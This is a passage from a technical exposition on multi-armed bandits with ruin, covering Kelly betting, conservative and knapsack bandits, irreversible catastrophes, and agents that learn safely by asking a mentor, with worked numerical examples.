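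an agent that pulls only that arm goes broke with probability at most δ. For B = 9 and δ = 5%, θ is 0.333. The busy arm gives 0.988 and passes, while the quiet arm gives 1.008 and fails. The expectation on the left comes from the moment-generating function, which Riou and colleagues list among the measures that earlier work on risk-averse bandits used. Here θ depends on the starting budget, so an agent that wanted to apply the test as play went on would have to recalculate it after each reward.

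Even with a better risk measure, the agent must still learn which arms do well under it. Cassel, Mannor and Zeevi (2018), in *A General Approach to Multi-Armed Bandits Under Risk Criteria*, systematically treated risk criteria that earlier papers had handled one at a time. *Asymptotic Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Risk-Averse Bandits with Sub-Gaussian Rewards* (2026) gives a version of Thompson sampling with the best possible regret on each fixed problem for any continuous risk measure, including the Sharpe ratio for normal arms. For rewards with bounded support, the result requires only that the measure be continuous.

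These guarantees concern regret over a long horizon with no ruin threshold, so an agent with a small budget may still exhaust it while learning which arm is safe.

### Staking a fraction of wealth

The Kelly criterion, named after J. L. Kelly, maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. It avoids ruin by changing the size of the bet. If a gambler stakes a fraction f of current wealth on an arm that wins with probability p, wealth is multiplied by 1 + f after a win and 1 − f after a loss. The average growth per round in the logarithm is

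g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f),

which is highest at f = 2p − 1 when p is above one half. For an arm that wins 60% of the time, the best fraction is 0.2 and the growth rate is about 0.020, enough to double typical wealth every 34 rounds. A loss leaves 80% of the wealth in place, so the gambler never reaches zero. *Adversarial Thermodynamics* (2025) contrasts this multiplicative growth with the additive accumulation of work by an engine. Rewards in the survival bandit are also additive.

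Regret behaves differently when it is measured in the logarithm of wealth. If the gambler's first bet is on an arm that wins 40% of the time instead of 60%, the expected logarithm of wealth falls by 0.2 × ln 1.5, or 0.081. That reduces typical final wealth by about 8%, however long play goes on. A wrong pull in the survival bandit also loses a fixed share of what the agent would have earned. But on a logarithmic scale a fixed share is a fixed amount, so the loss per round approaches zero as the horizon grows.

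Recent results show how small regret can be by this measure. For betting on a single stream of bounded data, *Cover meets Robbins while Betting on Bounded Data* (2026) obtains regret of order ln n after n rounds, and of order ln ln n on almost every path. *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2026) extends log-optimal betting to several arms, with strategies that reach the best long-run growth rate without advance knowledge of which arm provides it.

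Even small regret can matter if investors compete. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) shows that when investors' wealth compounds, their regret determines their shares of total wealth. If one investor's regret in log-wealth exceeds another's by ln T, its wealth relative to the other's falls in proportion to 1/T, so its market share shrinks towards zero even though its regret is sublinear.

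An agent whose wealth never reaches zero can still lose almost all of it. If a gambler keeps staking a fifth of current wealth on a fair coin, the logarithm of that wealth falls by about 0.02 per round on average, and after 1,000 rounds the gambler typically has about a billionth of the starting amount. The same thing happens in statistical tests that treat evidence as winnings from bets against a hypothesis. *Almost sure null bankruptcy of testing-by-betting strategies* (2026) shows that, for hypotheses about the mean of bounded data, the wealth of many successful strategies tends to zero when the hypothesis is true. This is harmless for a statistician, who uses the bets only to measure evidence, but an investor would have lost almost everything.

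In the survival bandit, the agent can't choose its stake. Every pull puts up to one unit at risk, which is half the wealth of an agent with a budget of 2. At that fraction, even the arm that wins 60% of the time has a negative growth rate, about −0.034 per round. Smaller stakes would reduce the risk of ruin. *Evaluating Model-Free Policy Optimization in Masked-Action Environments via an Exact Blackjack Oracle* (2026) points out that multiplying a constant stake by some factor has the same effect on ruin as dividing starting wealth by that factor. Betting a tenth of a unit on each pull would therefore make a budget of 3 equivalent to a budget of 30, and with the same arm the probability of ruin would fall from 0.30 to about five in a million.

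With the stake fixed, expected log-wealth can't rank policies. If every arm sometimes loses and the horizon is at least B, every policy has some chance of losing B times in a row. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so every policy's expected log-wealth is too. Adding one unit to the final budget before taking the logarithm avoids this, but it makes the agent very cautious at long horizons. In the three-arm example with B = 9 and T = 20,000, committing to arm 1 scores about 6.6 and committing to arm 2 scores about 6.9, so the agent would choose arm 2 and earn 998 units on average instead of 1,732. A longer horizon strengthens this preference, because doubling the reward adds only ln 2 to a survivor's score, while the score lost by going broke grows with ln T.

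## Assumptions that make sublinear regret possible again

One can keep ordinary regret as the objective and change the problem instead. The impossibility proof assumes that the budget stays fixed as the horizon grows, that every arm can lose, that the agent has no reliable information about which arm is best, and that ruin is final. Relaxing one of these assumptions can make sublinear regret possible again, though sometimes only with a further assumption.

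### A budget that grows with the horizon

Suppose that rewards are −1, 0 or +1 and that the agent divides its budget equally among the K arms, as the EXPLOIT policies do. Write Γ for the sum of the arms' ruin exponents. By the formula of Riou and colleagues, the agent's probability of ruin is exp(−BΓ/K). Ruin costs it at most μ* for each remaining round, so the expected reward lost to ruin is at most

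μ*T exp(−BΓ/K).

For any fixed arms with Γ > 0, the loss is sublinear if B grows without limit, however slowly. This follows from Riou and colleagues' formula, although they keep B fixed and don't draw this conclusion. If B is at least K ln T / Γ, the exponential is at most 1/T, so the loss is at most μ*, which never exceeds one unit.

For the three arms used throughout, Γ is 0.916, so the budget K ln T / Γ is about 32 at T = 20,000 and 45 at T = 1,000,000. At the shorter horizon, 27 units are enough to bring the expected loss from ruin below one unit. The table also shows how much the agent loses by never returning to arm 1, the best-paying arm, after that arm has used up its share.

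| Budget B | Reward lost to ruin, T = 20,000 | Reward lost by dropping arm 1 for good |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 128 | 448 |
| 18 | 8.2 | 258 |
| 27 | 0.5 | 134 |
| 93 | less than 0.000001 | 1.0 |

Dropping arm 1 causes a greater loss than ruin at every budget in the table, and the restart rule of EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE does little to reduce it. With B = 27 and n = 1, an agent earning 0.05 per round from arm 2 needs about 14,000 rounds to reach the first restart, which happens at a budget of 729. An agent with a comfortable starting budget should try dropped arms again much sooner.

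Even UCB1, which ignores the budget, has sublinear regret on any fixed arms if B grows without limit. If play never ended, its average reward would approach μ* > 0, so its cumulative reward would have a lowest point, and the probability that this point is −B or lower tends to zero as B grows. However, this probability may fall only as a power of B, whereas with budget shares it falls exponentially. The cause is an unlucky start on the good arm, as with rare large losses in ordinary bandits. A run of losses of length proportional to ln B can keep UCB1 on a losing arm long enough to use up the whole budget. To keep the loss from ruin bounded, UCB1 may need a budget that grows as a power of T, while equal shares need one that grows only like ln T.

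The budget K ln T / Γ depends on the arms, which the agent doesn't know. If an arm pays +1 or −1 and has a small mean μ, its ruin exponent is about 2μ, so the required budget has no upper limit as μ approaches zero. Suppose that this is the only arm with a positive mean. The loss from ruin is then about μT exp(−2μB/K). It is small when μ is tiny, because there is little to earn, and small when μ is large, because ruin is rare. It peaks at μ = K/(2B), where it equals

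KT/(2eB), or about 0.18KT/B.

With three arms, T = 20,000 and B = 27, the loss from ruin peaks at about 410 units, when the good arm has a mean of 0.056. No other arms with rewards of −1, 0 and +1 give a larger loss, so any budget that grows with T makes the loss from ruin sublinear even in the worst case. But a budget proportional to ln T only reduces the worst case to order T/ln T. Matching the √T rate of ordinary bandits requires a budget that grows like √T.

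### An arm that never loses

If some arm never gives a negative reward, a fixed budget can be enough, even if the agent doesn't know which arm it is. Riou and colleagues show that an agent with B > K − 1 can avoid ruin completely by trying each arm once and then always pulling the one with the highest average reward. The agent loses at most one unit overall on each arm other than the loss-free one. Once an arm's total falls below zero, its average is negative, and the agent never pulls it again because the loss-free arm's average is at least zero.

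To earn well too, Riou and colleagues suggest running UCB while the budget exceeds K − 1 and otherwise pulling an arm that has never given a negative reward. A loss that takes the budget to K − 1 or below leaves more than K − 2 units and shows that one arm can lose. At most K − 2 of the remaining arms can still produce a first loss, of one unit each, so the budget stays positive.

The condition on B matters. Suppose that nine of ten arms always lose, the tenth always wins, and the agent tries them in random order. With B = 9 it goes broke if the winning arm comes last, which has probability 0.1. With B = 3 it goes broke if the winning arm is not among the first three, which has probability 0.7. In both cases the loss grows in proportion to T.

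The loss-free arm must also sometimes give a positive reward, so that the agent can use it to rebuild the budget. Suppose it gives +1 once in 100 rounds and nothing otherwise, while the best arm earns 0.2 per round. Recovering one lost unit then takes 100 rounds and adds about 19 units of regret, however long the horizon is.

An arm that always pays zero, such as cash, lets an agent avoid ruin but doesn't restore sublinear regret. An agent down to its last unit can keep choosing cash, but then it earns nothing for the rest of the horizon. To earn anything, it has to risk that unit on an arm that may lose, so the argument about a wrong first pull still applies to its first pull of an arm other than cash.

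### A baseline arm with a known mean

Firms that test new products or prices usually have an existing option to fall back on. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company called Zonlex that wants to try new content on its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any time. They add a default arm, arm 0, to K unknown alternatives. At first they assume that the agent knows the default's mean μ_0, and that every mean lies between 0 and 1. Let M_t be the sum of the means of the arms that the agent pulls in the first t rounds. The constraint is

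M_t ≥ (1 − α)μ_0 t in every round t,

with α = 0.1 for Zonlex.

The difference between the two sides is the agent's allowance for exploration. Each pull of the default arm adds αμ_0 to it, and pulling a worse arm may reduce it. The Conservative UCB algorithm first finds the arm that UCB would pull. It then estimates what the allowance would be after that pull, using the lowest plausible mean for each alternative. If the estimate is zero or more, the agent pulls that arm. Otherwise, it pulls the default.

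With μ_0 = 0.5 and α = 0.1, each default pull adds 0.05. An untested arm might have a mean of zero, in which case one pull would use up 0.45. The agent therefore pulls the default arm nine times before its first experiment, in round 10. With α = 0.01 it has to wait until round 100.

Wu and colleagues prove that the algorithm satisfies the constraint with a chosen high probability and that its regret is at most of order

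√(KTL) + KL/(αμ_0),

where L grows logarithmically with T. UCB has the first term in any case, so the second is the price of caution. They compare this with a simpler method that pulls the default arm until it has saved enough for all later exploration, which multiplies the whole regret by about 1/(αμ_0). With four alternatives, T = 10,000 and αμ_0 = 0.05, and ignoring constants and logarithms, Conservative UCB loses about 200 + 80 = 280 units and the simpler method about 4,000. Up to the logarithmic factor, no algorithm can improve on Conservative UCB in the worst case. This is true even if the constraint applies only in the last round. Learning μ_0 during play instead of knowing it in advance leaves the order of the regret unchanged.

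If α shrinks like 1/T, the regret added by caution becomes linear in T. The default arm then provides only a fixed allowance, αμ_0T, over the whole horizon. Wu and colleagues call this case "trivially hard", and it is the closest equivalent in their model to a fixed budget B.

The constraint also applies to the means of the arms, unlike a floor on cumulative reward, so an agent that always pulls the default arm satisfies it even if the rewards it receives are terrible. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the constraint to the rewards received, for uses such as health care and investment, where the agent must not fall below the allowed fraction of the baseline. In both versions, play continues after the agent breaks the constraint.

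A known arm can also help in the survival bandit, but a positive mean is not enough. An agent with a budget of 9 that faces the three arms and relies on arm 1, knowing only that its mean is positive, goes broke 13% of the time, twice as often as with equal shares. An agent that knows arm 2 is the safest can pull it until the budget reaches T^(1/4) and then switch to UCB1. Its probability of ruin approaches 0.2%, the lowest possible, and its surviving runs earn μ* per round on average in the limit, so its regret is sublinear even compared with the clairvoyant policy. It needs to know the horizon and which arm is safest, but not how much any arm pays.

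### Resources that run out

In the standard model of bandits with knapsacks, the agent has a supply of one or more resources, and every pull gives a reward and uses up some of each. Play ends when any resource runs out. A typical case is a seller with limited stock who doesn't know how demand depends on price.

Running out of supply doesn't prevent sublinear regret in this model because researchers usually let the supply grow in proportion to the horizon. A seller with 10,000 items who sells 100 of them at bad prices while learning has misused 1% of the stock. If both stock and horizon are ten times larger and learning takes 200 items, the share falls to 0.2%. The best policy also exhausts the stock near the horizon.

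Riou and colleagues point to two differences between the standard knapsack model and their survival bandit. Resources in the knapsack model only shrink, or at least shrink on average, while a good arm in the survival bandit increases the budget. The survival bandit also starts with a small, fixed budget.

Kumar and Kleinberg (2022), in *Non-monotonic Resource Utilization in the Bandits with Knapsacks Problem*, allow resources to grow as well as shrink, and their guarantees hold even if the initial supply is a small constant. They call the change in a resource its drift. Their benchmark is the best fixed mixture of arms that uses no more than the initial supply over the horizon, on average. In symbols, if p_x is the share of rounds given to arm x, r_x its mean reward and d_x its mean drift, the benchmark maximises Σ p_x r_x subject to

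Σ p_x d_x ≥ −B/T for each resource.

Suppose there is one resource and B/T is negligible. One arm earns 0.3 per round and adds 0.2 to the stock on average, another earns 1 and uses 0.3, and a third earns nothing and adds 0.2. The best mixture plays the first arm in 60% of rounds and the second in 40%, which keeps the stock level and earns 0.58 per round.

Following these percentages regardless of the current stock would let it drift down to zero. If the agent knows the distributions, Kumar and Kleinberg's policy compares the stock with a target of c ln(T − t), and pulls the arm that restocks when the stock is below the target and the arm that consumes when it is above. The chance of running out while restocking from a stock of b falls exponentially in b, so a logarithmic reserve is enough, which is also why a budget of order ln T is enough in the survival bandit. The target falls as the end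 approaches, so that little stock is left over. The policy's regret is bounded by a constant that does not depend on the horizon.

An agent that doesn't know the distributions first pulls the arms in turn until it has identified which arms belong in the best mixture and which resources limit it. It keeps testing those arms until its estimates are precise enough, then follows a version of the target rule. The identification and testing take on the order of log T rounds, and the total regret is also of order log T.

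The constants can be large. The proof requires c to be at least 6/δ², where δ is the size of the smallest average drift. In the example this makes c at least 150, so at T = 20,000 the target starts near 1,500 units. An agent that gains 0.2 units per round would need about 7,400 rounds to reach it. The results also exclude arms whose average drift is exactly zero, because with one such arm even an informed agent can have regret of order √T.

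The most important assumption is the null arm, which Kumar and Kleinberg describe as the option to stay idle until supplies return. It earns nothing, but it never reduces any resource and increases each of them on average. The agent must pull it whenever a resource falls below one unit, so running out of a resource delays play instead of ending it.

Suppose an agent with a budget of 3 pulls only the arm that wins 60% of the time. Its probability of ruin is 0.296, so if ruin is final, it loses about 59,000 units on average over a million rounds. Suppose instead that a broke agent can wait, and that one unit arrives in each waiting round with probability 0.05. Each wait lasts 20 rounds on average, during which the agent misses 4 units of reward. After restarting with one unit, it goes broke again with probability 2/3, so it goes broke 0.89 times on average. Its total expected loss is about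 3.6 units.

An investor with a salary, or a shop with regular deliveries, has something like a null arm. Riou and colleagues object that most of the situations that motivate their model have no such arm. For example, when a clinical trial has stopped after too many failures, waiting doesn't restore its allowance.

### Losses that savings cannot absorb

So far, every remedy works by giving the agent a reserve or a way to rebuild one. A reserve doesn't help if a single choice can end play however much the agent has saved. Suppose arm 1 always pays 0.5, and that arm 2 is one of two kinds:

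- In world A, arm 2 always pays 1.
- In world B, each pull of arm 2 ends play with probability 0.1 and otherwise pays 1.

An informed agent always pulls arm 2 in world A and earns T. In world B it can earn at least 0.5T by always pulling arm 1. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't have sublinear regret in both.

Let N be the number of times the agent pulls arm 2 in world A. Its regret there is 0.5(T − N). In world B it sees the same rewards and makes the same choices until play ends. It therefore earns at most 0.5(T − N) from arm 1. Its i-th pull of arm 2 pays only if play has survived i such pulls, which has probability 0.9^i, so arm 2 adds at most 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 9. Its regret in world B is then at least

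0.5T − 0.5(T − N) − 9 = 0.5N − 9.

The two regrets add up to at least 0.5T − 9, so one of them is at least 0.25T − 4.5. At T = 20,000 that is about 4,995 units. If the agent makes random choices, the same argument applies to the average value of N.

Waiting to try arm 2 doesn't solve the problem. At T = 20,000, pulling arm 2 in the first round loses about 1,000 units on average in world B. An agent that pulls only arm 1 for the first 10,000 rounds saves 5,000 units, but its next pull of arm 2 is just as likely to end play. The expected loss from that pull in world B falls to about 500 units only because half the horizon has passed. In world A, the agent gives up 5,000 units by waiting that long.

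Gathering evidence about which world the agent is in is equally risky. An agent that starts with even odds on the two worlds needs to survive 28 pulls of arm 2 before it can be 95% sure that it is in world A. In world B, attempting those 28 pulls would end play 95% of the time.

Restarts would make the problem easy. If play restarted every 100 rounds, the agent could pull arm 2 until that arm ended play. It would lose nothing in world A and at most 50 units in world B, where it would then know to pull arm 1. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe that learning theory usually assumes either that play restarts in this way or that no action has irreversible effects. They study what an agent can do without either assumption if it can ask someone for help.

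### Asking a mentor

In this model, the agent sees an input in each round, such as a description of a patient or a traffic situation. It either chooses an action itself or asks a mentor, who has a fixed policy and shows the agent which action that policy takes. One example of a mentor is a human driver who can take over from a robotic car. The reward includes no penalty for asking, but the number of questions must be sublinear in T, so that the agent eventually acts with almost no help.

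The payoff of an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The agent never observes these probabilities. Its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the payoffs, and regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's:

R_T = Π μ_t(x_t, mentor's action) − Π μ_t(x_t, agent's action).

Here x_t is the input in round t and μ_t gives the payoff of each action. Plaut and colleagues want R_T itself to tend to zero, a much stricter requirement than sublinear regret. Suppose an agent makes √T dangerous choices in T rounds, each with a 10% chance of catastrophe. Its share of dangerous choices tends to zero, as in an ordinary bandit with sublinear regret. But over 10,000 rounds it makes 100 dangerous choices, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%.

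The agent must be able to apply the mentor's answer for one input to others. Plaut and colleagues assume that an action the mentor would take for one input is almost as good for a similar one. If two inputs are a distance d apart, responding to one with the mentor's action for the other changes the payoff by at most Ld, where L is a constant that the agent needn't know.

This assumption alone is not enough, because the mentor's policy may be too complicated to infer from a small share of its answers. Their first theorem shows that an agent that asks a sublinear number of questions can still have arbitrarily poor regret, even if the mentor never causes a catastrophe.

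Their positive result adds the assumption that the agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. Either of two conditions is sufficient:

- The class has finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes an adversary who chooses the inputs can force on a good learner.
- The class has finite VC dimension, which limits how many inputs its policies can label in every possible way, and the inputs are random enough not to concentrate in tiny regions.

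Under either condition, their algorithm's regret tends to zero and its number of questions is sublinear. The same bound holds if the payoffs are added instead of multiplied.

In a version of the two worlds, the agent may need to ask very few questions. Suppose each input is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and arm 2 is safe below an unknown threshold θ and dangerous above it. The mentor pulls arm 2 below θ and arm 1 above it. If the agent knows that the mentor uses a threshold in this way, it needs to ask only when a new input falls between the highest input for which the mentor chose arm 2 and the lowest for which the mentor chose arm 1. This gap shrinks quickly. With θ = 0.5, the agent asks about 20 questions in 20,000 rounds and never makes a choice that the mentor would not make.

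This result depends on random inputs. An adversary could place each new input inside the gap, close to one end, and the agent would have to keep asking. Rules with an unknown threshold have a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension, so they satisfy only the condition that requires random inputs.

The benchmark is the mentor's performance, which may be poor. A mentor who always pulls arm 1 keeps the agent safe in both of the original worlds. The agent has no regret relative to that mentor, but in world A it earns only half of what is available. The product of payoffs doesn't include this loss, because it measures only the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

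*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to high reward in Markov decision processes, where an action can change the agent's state and therefore its later options. The agent may face infinitely many states and irreversible changes, and it never restarts. If it can ask a mentor and apply what it learns to similar states, both its regret and its number of questions are sublinear. The proof is a three-step reduction, so it applies to more than one algorithm. Plaut and colleagues suggest that this may be the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded and high-stakes environment without restarts.

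The survival bandit is also a Markov decision process, with the budget as the state and ruin as a state the agent can't leave. Suppose the mentor follows the informed agent's rule for the three arms at T = 20,000, pulling arm 2 at budgets up to 11 and arm 1 above 11. If the agent starts with a budget of 9 and knows the mentor's rule has a single threshold, it can ask the mentor what to do at 9, then again when it first reaches 10, 11 and 12. At lower budgets it already knows to pull arm 2. After at most four questions, it can follow the mentor's policy exactly.
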